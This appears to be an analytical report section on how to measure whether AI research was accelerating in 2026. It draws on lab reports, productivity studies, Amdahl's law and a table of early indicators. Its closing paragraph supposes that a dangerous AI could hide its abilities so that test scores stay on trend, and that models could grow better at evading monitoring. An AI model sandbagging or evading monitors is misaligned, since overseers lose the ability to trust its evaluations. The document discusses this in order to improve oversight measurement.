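Companies disagreed in 2026 about whether AI progress had sped up, and why. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that it had clearly sped up since the summer, partly because AI was helping to build its successors, as reported in cnBeta's *Google被传接近实现“递归自我改进”突破 AI行业减速呼声引发新争议* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant overall acceleration of AI research, though AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. According to Decrypt's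 *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), DeepMind's internal index had risen steadily, and the company credited Argon's above-trend score to more computing and organisational investment.

At the end of November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs by itself.

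These two accounts are less contradictory than they sound. The October report came before three of the four Gemini 4 models, so AI's contribution may have grown since then. AI could also have been a major factor without raising the overall pace, if good ideas were getting harder to find and progress would otherwise have slowed. A steady index can't rule this out, because nobody can observe how fast DeepMind would have progressed without AI. The company's incentives may also have differed. A safety report that found a significant speed-up might have led to demands for stronger safeguards, while a chief describing a run of new products has reason to emphasise progress.

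Ho and colleagues' estimates show that the effects of better research and more computing can easily look alike. They attribute about 0.3 units of the index's yearly rise of 0.55 to better methods and the rest to more computing. If AI doubled the rate at which researchers improve their methods and computing grew as before, the index would rise by 0.85 units a year. That is 1.55 times the old pace, below the twofold threshold in their detection method. A company could get the same extra 0.3 units in a year from a further increase in computing of about sixfold. The contribution from better methods is very uncertain, ranging from 0.1 to 0.5 units, but doubling even 0.5 would make the index rise only 1.9 times as fast.

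To tell these causes apart, someone has to measure what goes into the research as well as what comes out. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measurements and reports a snapshot of each from inside the company:

1. how much AI research and development AI itself performs
2. how well people oversee the actions of AI agents
3. how the company allocates its computing

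Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and check such figures. Knowing how Anthropic allocates computing would help outsiders tell whether faster progress comes from a better research process or a larger budget. The measure of AI's share of research should give the earliest warning. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, call AI's acceleration of AI research the leading indicator most relevant to sudden gains. They wrote the report for the research organisation RAND, using AI models to draft most of it. They think yearly assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s, and prefer to track several imperfect signals in real time.

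Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise any forecast of slow progress if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research, but AI's share of research is hard to define. *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), a Chinese essay on self-improving AI from 虎嗅网, reports that AI produced 91.3% of DeepMind's code changes as of September. Only 11.9% of proposed changes counted as fully autonomous, meaning that they needed fewer than three rounds of human instruction. If code changes stood in for research, DeepMind would be well above the threshold by the first measure and far below it by the second.

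The share of code written by AI also doesn't measure how fast a company is progressing. A company could have AI write all its code and progress no faster if its researchers were still waiting for experiments to finish.

### Does faster coding reach the economy?

In software, a large gain in one task can lead to a smaller gain in the final product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

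A simple formula, which engineers know as Amdahl's law, can explain such a gap:

overall speed = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s/k)

Here s is the share of the work that speeds up and k is how many times faster it becomes. A 180% rise means k is 2.8. If writing code was 36% of the work behind a release and everything else took as long as before, releases would rise by 30%. Even infinitely fast coding would then raise them by only 56%. This calculation fits the figures but doesn't prove the explanation, since programmers may also have produced more code that nobody needed. 虎嗅网 applies the same law to AI research, where training a large model takes months.

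An observer who counted code would have reported a boom, while one who counted downloads might have reported very little growth. Both could have been right, because they were measuring different stages of production. If releases lag only because the rest of the work has to be reorganised, they should start to catch up within a few years.

The economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI across the American economy "debatable and not large" in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026). He estimated that building data centres had raised GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effects of the accompanying stock market boom. Spread over three years, the larger estimate adds about 0.2 percentage points a year to growth, far too little to distinguish from normal variation.

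This spending could also cause a false alarm, because building a data centre adds to GDP even if the AI inside never does useful work. Output per head might rise for the same reason, then fall back when construction slows.

### Which measure would move first?

The accounts of AI-driven growth from the previous section imply different early signs. The table gives the likely order for each.

| What drives growth | What should move first | What should follow |
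|---|---|---|
| AI research speeds itself up (Tadepalli, Kokotajlo) | AI's share of research, and the time each advance takes | Combined indices, then output |
| Companies buy more computing | Spending on chips and data centres | Perplexity and combined indices |
| Weaker AI is already very useful (Christiano in 2018) | Productivity in the industries that adopt AI, along with the indices | World output, over several years |
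| AI workers become cheaper than people (Erdil and Besiroglu) | The cost of having AI do a whole job, compared with wages | Investment in AI workers, then output |
| AI starts a new growth mode (Hanson) | Output of the AI sector, measured separately | World output |
| AI makes a sudden leap (Yudkowsky) | Tests inside one company, if anything | Possibly nothing in time to act |

The evidence from late 2026 fits the first two rows best. Companies were automating much of their coding and spending heavily on computing, and AI was advancing quickly, but the effect on productivity was small. That small effect is at most weak evidence against Christiano's old view, because businesses need time to adopt new tools. The evidence against his view would be stronger if AI became able to do most office work and office productivity still didn't change for several years.

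Someone who followed only GDP would notice the change late on either Kokotajlo's or Hanson's account. In Kokotajlo's, AI could shift power before it raises growth, and in Hanson's, the new sector starts small. Separate figures for the AI sector would help only with the problem Hanson describes.

Comparing measures would give the best evidence about the two most likely causes of a speed-up. If the combined indices sped up while computing grew at its old rate, better research would be the likely cause, and a rising share of work done by AI would suggest that AI was responsible for the improvement. If computing sped up as well, the indices alone could not show how much AI had contributed. Companies hold most of these figures and have commercial reasons to keep them private, so outsiders may see the results of a speed-up months before they can learn its cause.

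All of these measures assume that models perform at full ability when tested. If a dangerous AI hid its abilities, as Yudkowsky fears, its scores would stay on trend even as its real abilities rose faster. Kaplan wants companies to track how well models can evade monitoring, as well as their general capability and how much they speed up research. If models quickly got better at evading monitoring, a steady index would be much less reassuring.
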